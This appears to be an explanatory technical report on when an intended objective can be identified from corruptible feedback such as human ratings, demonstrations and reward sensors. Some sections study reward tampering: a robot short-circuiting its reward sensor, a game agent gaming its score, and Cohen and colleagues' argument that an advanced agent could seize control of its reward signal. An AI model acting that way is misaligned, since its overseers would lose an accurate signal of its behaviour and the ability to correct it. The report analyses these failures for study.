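# Which assumptions make an intended objective identifiable from corruptible feedback

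## What it means to identify an objective from feedback that can be wrong

Many AI systems learn their objective from people because nobody can write the objective down as a rule. For example, no one can write code that decides whether an answer to a medical question is helpful and honest. Developers instead collect evidence about what people want, such as scores, choices between two answers, or recordings of someone doing the task, and have the system infer an objective from it. All of this evidence consists of reports, which can be wrong in the same way repeatedly. Raters may favour the longer of two answers because it looks more thorough, and a person demonstrating a task may have a bad habit.

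The *intended objective* is what the designers or users want the system to pursue. A *feedback channel* is a source of evidence about that objective, such as a rater, a sensor, an automated judge or a demonstrator. *Corruption* is any systematic difference between what a channel reports and what the intended objective implies. Identifying the intended objective means inferring it from these reports, and whether that is possible depends on what one assumes about the corruption.

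### How systems learn an objective

The usual mathematical setting is reinforcement learning. An agent in some state takes an action and moves to a new state, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal policy earns the highest total reward on average, with later rewards usually shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the response. Formal models write the intended objective as a "true reward", which the learner observes only through its feedback channels.

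Sometimes the channel is a program that checks an answer against a rule or runs the code. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes training with such checks in mathematics and coding. Where no such check exists, the two dominant kinds of feedback are rubrics and preferences, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). A rubric is a list of criteria, and a language model typically scores each response against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this makes the training depend heavily on how good that judge is.

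Raters express preferences by comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, known as RLHF. Developers first train a language model to imitate good human-written responses. They then fit a *reward model*, which predicts the raters' choices by scoring each response. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its behavior before this step.

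To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how raters choose. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two equally good answers split the raters evenly. A gap of 1 in score gives the better answer 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The formula allows for mistakes that are more common when the answers are close in quality. It does not account for a rater who leans towards the worse answer for reasons unrelated to quality.

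Learning from demonstrations requires a similar assumption. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. To do this, it needs a model of how the demonstrator acts, for example that they always act optimally or that they make mistakes in a known pattern.

### Too little data, random noise and corruption

A single survey question shows the difficulty. In a very large sample, 62% of raters report preferring answer A to answer B. We want to know θ, the share who would prefer A if their judgement were undistorted, for example if they read both answers properly and weren't swayed by length or confident phrasing. θ may not equal 62%. Disagreement among raters is not itself a problem, because θ should reflect the views of people who really do prefer B.

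The share of raters who report preferring A could differ from the share in the population because the sample is small. With 100 raters, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a reported 62% could easily come from a population in which 54% or 70% would report preferring A. With a million raters, the standard error falls to a twentieth of a percentage point, and more data can make it as small as needed.

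Random noise can also be corrected if the errors cancel. If as many inattentive raters choose B when they prefer A as choose A when they prefer B, the totals are right even though some individual reports are wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions under which disagreement is mostly random error and pooling recovers the signal: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they hold stable views, and the rating interface captures those views without systematic distortion.

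Random errors do not always cancel, however. Suppose everybody prefers A and one rater in ten presses the wrong button by accident. As more raters take part, the reported share for A settles at 90% instead of 100%. Nobody prefers B, so no accidental votes for A offset the accidental votes for B. The slips therefore bias the share systematically, which makes them corruption for the purpose of estimating θ, even though each one is random.

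More familiar kinds of corruption come from what raters find attractive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that longer answers look more helpful and that raters prefer fluent answers even when they are wrong. If A is long, fluent and mistaken, each new batch of raters from the same population has the same bias towards it, so more data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) isolates this effect by assuming no sampling noise. Even then, if raters favour responses that endorse the user's stated view, the reward that best fits their choices also favours agreement.

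Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports a simulation in which a model learned to predict ratings from partly contaminated training data. Steady shifts of up to 2 points did more damage than random errors of around 3 points, but the two results come from different levels of contamination, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues studied real annotators and found that removing the most inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Chance could flip some close votes, but a 13-point shift in a mean is hard to attribute to noise. It is unclear whether the mean before or after the removal is closer to what people actually value.

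### Observational equivalence and the identified set

Econometricians have terms for problems that remain even with unlimited data. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) describes *identification* roughly as the question of whether we would know the quantity we want if we knew the whole population that the data come from. Two values of that quantity are *observationally equivalent* if, given the assumptions, either could have produced the same population of data. The quantity is *point-identified*, or simply *identifiable*, when no two different values are observationally equivalent. Otherwise, the values that fit both the data and the assumptions form the *identified set*. The quantity is *partially identified* when that set contains several values but still excludes some.

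Lewbel uses a household budget as an example. Suppose we know that people spend 30% of their budget on food, and we want to know the share they spend on clothing. Shares can't be negative and must add up to 100%, so the clothing share is between 0 and 70%. Better data on food won't narrow that range, but data on rent would, as would a believable assumption about how spending on clothing relates to spending on food.

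In the survey case, we observe that 62% of raters chose A, but we want to know θ. The raters may have judged well, in which case θ is 62%. Or θ may be 50%, and a taste for long answers moved enough raters to A to make up the difference. Both explanations predict the same reports, so choosing between them requires an assumption or a different kind of data.

The same thing happens when a system learns by watching what people do. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly picks among several options, each with an unknown success rate, and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some outcomes. Say one option succeeds 20% of the time, and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user then perceives a success rate of 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%. Compare a second user who sees outcomes correctly and whose option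 really succeeds 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the two users start with the same beliefs and follow the same learning rule, their choices have identical probabilities over any length of observation, so someone who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user is which.

A different kind of data can help when more of the same kind does not. Biechy and colleagues study confirmation bias, in which people discount results that contradict what they already believe. An observer who can make an option fail many times in a row can detect this bias, because an unbiased person gives up on the option while a biased person keeps choosing it. It is still unknown whether passive observation could detect it.

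*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) builds a practical method on keeping identification separate from sampling error. The analyst starts with the set of values that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each one shrinks the set. The aim is to show how much of the answer comes from the data and how much from the assumptions, whether or not the set shrinks to a single value. *Sensitivity analysis* instead starts with assumptions strong enough to give a single answer, then relaxes the most doubtful ones and reports the range that results.

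### What clean feedback leaves open

Corruption is not the only obstacle. Even if every channel worked exactly as the learner assumes, the reward function would remain partly undetermined.

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. If the reports in the survey case were undistorted, 62% would correspond to a reward gap of about 0.49. Rewards of 0.49 and 0 would fit, as would 100.49 and 100.

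In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what ambiguity about the reward function remains, for many kinds of feedback, even with unlimited data. They treat each kind of feedback as a function from reward functions to data, so two rewards that produce the same data can't be distinguished using that feedback. They also treat the intended use of the reward as a function, from rewards to some output such as an optimal policy. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for that use if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same output.

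One ambiguity that often remains is *potential shaping*, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so over a long path these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The total reward of every path from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case in a task that never ends.

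Skalse and colleagues prove that when raters compare complete paths and make errors of the Bradley-Terry form, unlimited data determine the reward up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state and arbitrary changes to the reward on steps the agent can never reach. If raters make no errors, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, since multiplying every reward by a positive number preserves every ranking. Noisy raters therefore reveal more than perfect ones, because their error rate shows how large the gap in reward between two paths is, while a perfect rater always picks the better path, however large the gap. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula exactly and the raters' sensitivity to reward is known, since doubling all the rewards and halving that sensitivity leaves every predicted choice the same.

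*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 proof that, in a standard model of noisy choice, one expert's demonstrations determine the reward only up to a state-dependent potential, no matter how rich the data are. Demonstrations from a flawless expert narrow down the reward even less because, according to Skalse and colleagues' analysis, they fit every reward under which the same actions are optimal equally well.

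Most of this does no harm when choosing actions in the environment where the learning took place. Skalse and colleagues find that nearly all the sources they study contain enough information to compute an optimal policy. The notable exception is error-free comparisons, which reveal only an order. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain why an order can be too little, using a choice between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the good outcome is worth 1, the mediocre one is worth 0, and the risky action ends in catastrophe one time in ten. The three outcomes rank in the same order whether the catastrophe is worth −5 or −20, but the risky action averages 0.4 in the first case, which makes it the better choice, and −1.1 in the second, which makes it much worse.

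Other uses depend more on getting the levels and scale of the rewards right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small worked example in which an operator decides whether to keep or replace an engine. The last column shows the rewards that a common method of learning from preferences recovers.

| Mileage | Action | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
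| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered numbers give the correct gap between keeping and replacing an engine at each mileage, 1.5 for the low-mileage engine and 0.7 for the high-mileage one. But comparisons across mileages are wrong. Keeping the high-mileage engine appears slightly better than keeping the low-mileage one, when it is actually much worse.

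Scale matters whenever the learned reward has to be weighed against something else. The final stage of RLHF weighs reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Lewbel points out that fixing the scale or level of a quantity by convention is harmless only when nothing of interest depends on it. In a study of how many dollars people would pay for a product, the scale is what the researcher wants to know.

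The most serious failures come from moving to a new environment. Suppose that in training an action leads to one of two states with equal chance. Demonstrations can determine only the action's average reward, so a reward of 10 for the first state and 0 for the second fits as well as the reverse. If the action always leads to the first state after deployment, it is worth 10 under one of these rewards and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any source of feedback that reveals only such averages, the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the state that follows an action, which is natural when people care about outcomes.

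A definition of "identifiable" therefore has to mention a purpose. In this report, an objective is identifiable if the assumptions and unlimited data determine it uniquely, apart from differences that do not matter for that purpose.

### Three families of assumption

Skalse and colleagues assume that the data arise in the way the learner supposes, though they acknowledge that human demonstrators seldom fit the standard models. Corruption breaks this assumption, and it is worse than the ambiguities above. Potential shaping never changes which action is best, but an evaluator's preference for long answers can put A above B when B is better. Formal models of corrupt rewards show precisely how little is identifiable if the corruption can take any form, so any progress depends on assumptions that restrict it.

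The restrictions fall into three groups. *Sparse corruption* is the assumption that at most a stated number or share of reports, raters or states is corrupt. The econometric bounds on corrupted data start from this assumption. A *trusted anchor* is a piece of feedback assumed to be correct, or a channel whose error rates are assumed to be known. A *structural link* is an assumed relation between channels, such as independence between two judges' errors.

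For the survey, someone might assume that at most one rater in ten gave a distorted report, measure the raters' error rates on questions with known answers, or add a second panel whose errors are independent of the first's. Each approach relies on a claim about the raters that could be false. Molinari quotes a 1950 warning from the econometricians Koopmans and Reiersøl against choosing a model because it makes the quantity researchers want identifiable. If the credible assumptions only narrow θ to a range, that range is the result, and a designer can still look for the policy with the best worst case across it.

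## Proofs that unrestricted corruption leaves the objective open

If there is no limit on how feedback can be corrupted, no amount of it determines the intended objective. Researchers have proved versions of this for reward signals and for human behaviour. The proofs are short, and their steps show what an assumption has to rule out before data can help.

### A model of corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add one ingredient to the usual reinforcement learning setting. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. A *corruption function* C takes the state and its true reward and returns the number that the agent does see:

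observed reward in s = C(s, R(s))

In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C then returns 1 in the shower whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward unchanged in rooms where the sensor works. In another example, taken from a real experiment, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score but lost every race. The model treats a software bug, a deceived supervisor and a hijacked sensor alike, because it considers only how far the observed reward departs from the true one in each state.

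The agent knows the set of worlds it might be in, but not which one it is in. Each world has its own true reward and corruption function. The *regret* of a policy in a world is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that world. Its *worst-case regret* is its largest regret in any world in the set.

If the corruption function C can be any function, the readings carry no information about the true reward. Any reward function fits the data when paired with a C that returns the observed readings regardless of the true reward, so the identified set contains every reward function.

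### The No Free Lunch theorem

An agent may have to act anyway, and Everitt and colleagues work out what its ignorance can cost. They assume that the possible reward levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that the agent can't exclude any reward function or any corruption function. They prove that every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy there is. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

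1. Take any world, with true reward R and corruption function C. In the mirror world, the true reward is R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s), and the corruption function is C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The even spacing ensures that 1 − R(s) is also a possible reward level.
2. Both worlds produce the same readings, since C⁻(s, R⁻(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s)). The agent therefore behaves identically in both, whatever its policy.
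3. At each step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. A policy that earns G over t steps in the original world earns t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can earn in the original world. The most that any policy can earn in the mirror world is then t − m.
5. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m.
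6. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original world. Choosing the world where this gap is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the robot divides ten steps between the shower and the kitchen, and its sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings may be correct, or they may be swapped. If the robot spends k steps in the shower, its regret is 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. The lowest regret it can guarantee is 5, which it achieves by splitting its time equally.

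With more rooms, the worst-case regret can exceed the theorem's lower bound. Suppose ten rooms have identical readings, but one has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0. Any policy spends, on average, at most a tenth of its time in at least one of the rooms, and that room could be the one with the reward. No policy can therefore guarantee regret below 90% of the maximum.

Everitt and colleagues call the theorem "not surprising", because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between what the agent observes and what is true. Real sensors and raters don't fail in every conceivable way, but the proof doesn't require them to. It requires only that whenever a world is possible, its mirror image is possible too. A set of just two corruption functions, one that leaves every reward unchanged and one that inverts every reward, meets this condition. Excluding bizarre errors is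 therefore not enough unless it also excludes the mirror images.

Designers usually do know something about their sensors, as the realism objection holds, but anyone who raises it accepts the main point, that the readings can't identify the objective without such knowledge. Designers can also easily choose the wrong restriction. Everitt and colleagues point out that the assumption that every reading is within some small distance of the truth fails in all their examples, since a corrupt state can have a high reading and a true reward of zero. They also prove that some natural learners can still do almost as badly as possible when only a few states are corrupt.

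### Whether reward refers to the world or to the signal

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) raises a problem that remains even if every reading so far has been correct. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, illustrates it with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number from the camera as its reward. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well, that reward equals the number on the box and that it equals the number that reaches the camera.

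An experiment can separate these hypotheses, though none can separate a world from its mirror image. The agent could put a piece of paper showing a different number in front of the camera. It would then receive the number on the paper, because the camera supplies its reward, and this would refute the hypothesis that the designers wanted it to hold. According to Cohen and colleagues' abstract, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, and "no observation can refute that". An agent that reaches this conclusion can get the most reward by controlling what the camera films, whatever happens to the world.

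Designers could try holding up papers during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as mistakes. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen replies that a slightly more complicated version of the rival hypothesis would fit the data just as well: reward equals the number reaching the camera whenever nobody is pressing the button. He leaves open whether enough such measures could make the hypothesis too complicated for an agent to consider, and says he would like people to study this.

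The argument rests on six premises, four of which concern what the agent comes to believe:

- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of testing them.
- It does not start out regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
- Testing is cheap.

The other two assumptions are that there is some way to seize control of the reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people who tried to stop it. They concern how dangerous the agent would be, but the identification problem arises without them.

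Cohen describes how the first four premises can fail. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis involving a computer on Earth that scores a simulated game, so the program would never test the latter. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would not find testing worthwhile. Cohen has also designed an agent that does not plan in the way the second premise describes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise look for designs in which tampering with the reward would not help the agent achieve its goals.

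A more basic objection is that reinforcement learning uses reward to select and adjust a system, and the resulting system may not pursue reward at all. The interviewer compares this to breeding from whichever dog in a litter performs best, so that no dog ever learns that treats exist. Cohen replies that, to do well, an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out during play what counts as success. So it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. This reply is convincing for systems that have to discover their goals while running, but less so for a system whose goals are settled by the end of training. Cohen accepts that narrow training could produce such a system, which would have what Cohen calls an enormous *inductive bias* towards the intended hypothesis, meaning that it favours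 that hypothesis before seeing any evidence. The dispute is therefore partly about which hypotheses training makes a system favour, and the rewards alone don't determine that.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

The most popular inductive bias is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether this bias is enough to recover a person's objective from their behaviour. They assume the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

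Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *planner* for the way a person gets from wants to actions. A planner is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and it includes the person's biases and mistakes as well as their reasoning. The observer sees only the person's policy π, and a planner and a reward are *compatible* with that behaviour if p(R) = π.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward function it is given and always return π. Not knowing the person's reward function is therefore like having a reward channel with arbitrary corruption. Armstrong and Mindermann apply Everitt and colleagues' theorem to conclude that a system acting on the person's behalf can't guarantee regret below half the maximum.

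If someone eats salad at lunch and cake late at night, a sensible explanation might be that they value their health and have less self-control when tired. The table lists four other pairs that predict exactly the same meals. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the eater |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | They want nothing and act by reflex |
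| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for all others | They want exactly what they eat and never make a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for all others | They dislike exactly what they eat and always choose the worst option |
| −p, the reverse of the sensible planner | −R, the reverse of the sensible reward | They want to be unhealthy and pursue every aim backwards |

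The last row works because Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Giving this planner the reversed reward yields −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. This row is the counterpart of the mirror world in the previous theorem. It is also the most worrying, because a system that adopted the reversed reward would work against everything the person values.

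A preference for simplicity does little to exclude these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Running the planner on the reward in the simplest pair that fits the behaviour gives π, and building any of the three degenerate pairs from π takes only a few more instructions. Each is therefore at most a small constant c longer than the simplest pair. Reversing a pair is also a short operation, and doing it twice gives back the original, so a pair and its reverse differ in length by at most c.

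The compatibility of all these pairs is a theorem. The two claims about complexity follow rigorously if the programming language can express the constructions within c extra symbols. In a rigged language, the sensible pair could have the code "0" and every other pair a very long code. There is no agreed definition of a "reasonable" language that would rule this out, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small c should be.

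They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that an accurate account of someone's biases needs a great deal of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

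The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The shortest description of how a person behaves might itself include what they want and how they think. The degenerate pairs would then consist of that description plus a short wrapper, so the sensible pair would be the simplest. The usual way of turning program length into probability halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so a 20-bit advantage would favour the sensible pair by about a million to one.

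The argument about the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture. A program that picks the lowest number from a list is about as long as one that picks the highest, and changing the signs in a list of rewards barely changes its length, so length gives no reason to prefer the sensible pair to its reverse.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs stay close to minimum complexity when the measure includes running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow hybrids, such as one that uses one degenerate pair to explain lunch and another to explain late-night snacks.

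### Why more environments help only if the planner is known

These results closely resemble the older problem that even a perfect demonstrator's behaviour fits many rewards. Watching the same demonstrator in different environments partly solves that problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity concerns only the reward's zero point and unit, and it never affects behaviour. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because one environment may not offer the choices that would tell two rewards apart.

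They prove that an experimenter who can design the environments freely can remove the second kind to any precision if the demonstrator always acts optimally. The procedure first finds the best state by pairing up states and letting the demonstrator stay or move to the other state in the pair. Each round halves the candidates, and a similar search finds the worst state. For every remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the demonstrator is indifferent shows where the state lies on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 27 environments.

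Amin and Singh acknowledge that such an experimenter is unrealistically powerful, and they also study one who can only add walls to a maze. A sequel, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), focuses on learning rewards that carry over to new tasks.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar result with far fewer environments for demonstrators who make random errors of a known kind. One environment determines such a demonstrator's reward only up to potential shaping, as Magnac and Thesmar proved. Cao and colleagues write the rewards that fit as

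f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, λ measures how noisy the choices are, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that might come next. The function v, which gives the value of being in each state, can be anything. This freedom exists because behaviour mixes up how much someone enjoys an action now with how much they value where it leads.

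Suppose a student chooses between studying and resting. Studying brings an immediate reward a and a payoff b one step later, after which the task ends. If resting is worth 0 and the student discounts the future by γ, the gap in value between the two is a + γb. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a patient student with γ = 0.9 who studies 97% of the time has a gap of about 3.5. This student might enjoy studying (a = 3.5, b = 0), or dislike it and want the payoff (a = −1, b = 5). If an impatient student with the same rewards and γ = 0.5 studies 82% of the time, their gap is about 1.5, and only a = −1 and b = 5 fit both students.

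Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two environments or two discount factors determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough to meet a condition stated exactly in the theorem. They warn that estimation errors matter more when the two are nearly alike. If the students' discount factors were 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.05 in the difference between the two gaps would change the estimate of b by 5.

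All this assumes that the observer knows the planner. Suppose instead that students lean *away* from what they value, exactly as strongly as the formula has them leaning towards it. Then a = 1 and b = −5 also predict 97% and 82%. Observing more students or different courses wouldn't help, because the reversed planner with the reversed reward produces the same choices as the original pair in every environment. The planner that ignores rewards can also produce all of those choices.

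Observing more environments can still show that a particular planner is wrong. If a third student with γ = 0.1 shares the same rewards, the original model predicts that they study 38% of the time, and a very different figure would refute it. Biechy and colleagues found that forcing an option to fail repeatedly exposes confirmation bias. This works for a similar reason, because they assume a learning rule that limits how a biased user can behave. Varied environments help to choose a planner from a restricted family, but they can't establish the restriction itself.

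### Normative assumptions

In everyday life, people do seem to work out what their friends want, even when the friends act foolishly, and they often agree with one another about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but note that their theorem applies to human observers too. People must therefore share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from watching behaviour. These *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

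People's success shows that suitable assumptions exist and are probably not hopelessly complicated. It is weaker evidence that the assumptions are correct, because people who share an assumption will agree with each other even if it is false. People also sometimes disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A person can also look at their own wants and assume that other people's are similar, but watching others' behaviour could not show that this is true.

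In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, one action has two natural but opposite interpretations. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, given the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, and Alice is acting rationally under both. A reversed reward can therefore fit the same behavior through a different belief, without an absurd planner.

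Examining Alice's decision procedure might show whether she wants the money or Bob. If it estimates Bob's hand from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If it relies on Bob's manner and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants Bob. Applying this test requires another assumption, about which part of the procedure represents "likely to win". Watching how she plays when she already knows Bob's cards would also be informative, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting this behaviour relies on a great many normative assumptions too.

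A follow-up post, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that simple normative assumptions can be enough to single out a reasonable reward function. But behaviour alone may not reveal that an assumption is wrong. One common normative assumption is that people make only random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann note that it fails when someone repeats the same mistake, because the observer takes the mistake for a preference. They also cite work in which a wrong model of the human reward function leads to confident but disastrous decisions.

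Knowing one fact about the objective for certain excludes only the reward functions that contradict it. Suppose we know that the salad-and-cake eater prefers comfort to pain. This excludes the reversed reward, but every reward function that agrees on that comparison remains possible, because each fits the eater's behavior when paired with a planner that ignores rewards. Similarly, if the robot's designers guarantee the reading in the laboratory, the robot knows the true reward there but nothing about the reward in the shower. To learn about the shower, it needs a limit on how many readings can be wrong, or some reason to think that errors in one place are related to errors in another.

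## Assuming that only part of the feedback is corrupt

The simplest such limit is a cap on the share of reports that are wrong. Statisticians have long used such caps to design *robust* estimates, which a few bad data points cannot move far. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, point out that the assumptions behind these estimates do not identify the quantity the researcher wants. They argue that it is more natural to estimate the range of values consistent with the data and the assumptions than to pick one value from it.

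### Bounds on a share

Suppose the survey in which 62% of raters report preferring answer A has 100 raters, no sampling error, and at most ten wrong reports. Then θ can be anywhere from 52% to 72%. It is 52% if ten of the raters who reported A would prefer B on undistorted judgement, and 72% if ten of those who reported B would prefer A.

Here the errors can depend on the raters' true preferences. Horowitz and Manski call such data *corrupted*, and call data *contaminated* when the errors occur independently of the true values. A software fault that overwrites a random tenth of the reports contaminates the data, even if it writes "A" every time. A bias toward long answers corrupts the data, because it changes only the reports of raters who would otherwise have picked the shorter answer.

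Contamination gives a narrower range for θ, because the correct reports are then a fair sample of all raters. If all ten wrong reports say A, 52 of the 90 correct ones also say A, and θ is 57.8%. If all ten say B, 62 of the 90 correct ones say A, and θ is 68.9%.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, an earlier version of the same paper, derive both ranges in general. Let Q be the reported share for A and p the share of reports that are wrong. Let a be the share of correct reports that say A, and b the share of wrong reports that say A. Finally, let c be the share who truly prefer A among the raters behind the wrong reports. Then

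Q = (1 − p)a + pb and θ = (1 − p)a + pc

Subtracting one from the other gives θ = Q + p(c − b). The reports reveal neither b nor c, so c − b could be anything from −1 to 1. Contamination adds the equation c = a, which makes θ equal to a, or (Q − pb)/(1 − p). Both ranges widen as p grows, so an analyst who knows only that p is at most λ can set p = λ:

- corrupted data: Q − λ ≤ θ ≤ Q + λ
- contaminated data: (Q − λ)/(1 − λ) ≤ θ ≤ Q/(1 − λ)

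with either range cut off at 0 and 1. The bounds are tight, meaning that only further information could exclude any value inside them.

| Cap on wrong reports | θ if corrupted | θ if contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% to 67% | 60.0% to 65.3% |
| 10% | 52% to 72% | 57.8% to 68.9% |
| 12% | 50% to 74% | 56.8% to 70.5% |
| 24% | 38% to 86% | 50.0% to 81.6% |
| 38% | 24% to 100% | 38.7% to 100% |

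The *breakdown point* of a conclusion is the amount of corruption at which the data stop supporting it. "Most raters prefer A" breaks down at 12% if the data are corrupted and at 24% if they are contaminated. Horowitz and Manski instead define an "identification breakdown point" as the cap at which the range reaches an end of the scale. In both cases this is 38%, well above the level at which the data stop showing which answer is better.

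The same approach works for scores. With a cap of 10%, the true median lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the reported scores if the data are corrupted, and between the 45th and 55th if they are contaminated. Means are less robust. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, the mean is 60 and the top tenth of scores average 95. In corrupted data, the true value behind each of those top scores could be 0, which would make the true mean 50.5. If the scale had no lower limit, the true mean could be arbitrarily low. In contaminated data, the worst case is that the top tenth should be removed, which leaves a mean of 56.1 regardless of the scale's limits.

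All of this depends on a believable cap on how much of the feedback is corrupt. Horowitz and Manski quote a robust-statistics textbook's estimate that gross errors make up 1–10% of routine data. A bias that most raters share would corrupt far more of the feedback than that.

### When nobody knows the corruption rate

Horowitz and Manski argue that even robust methods always assume a cap implicitly. An imitation learning example from *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without one. A learner copies an expert, but at each step it sees the expert's own action with probability 1 − η and a draw from some corrupting source with probability η.

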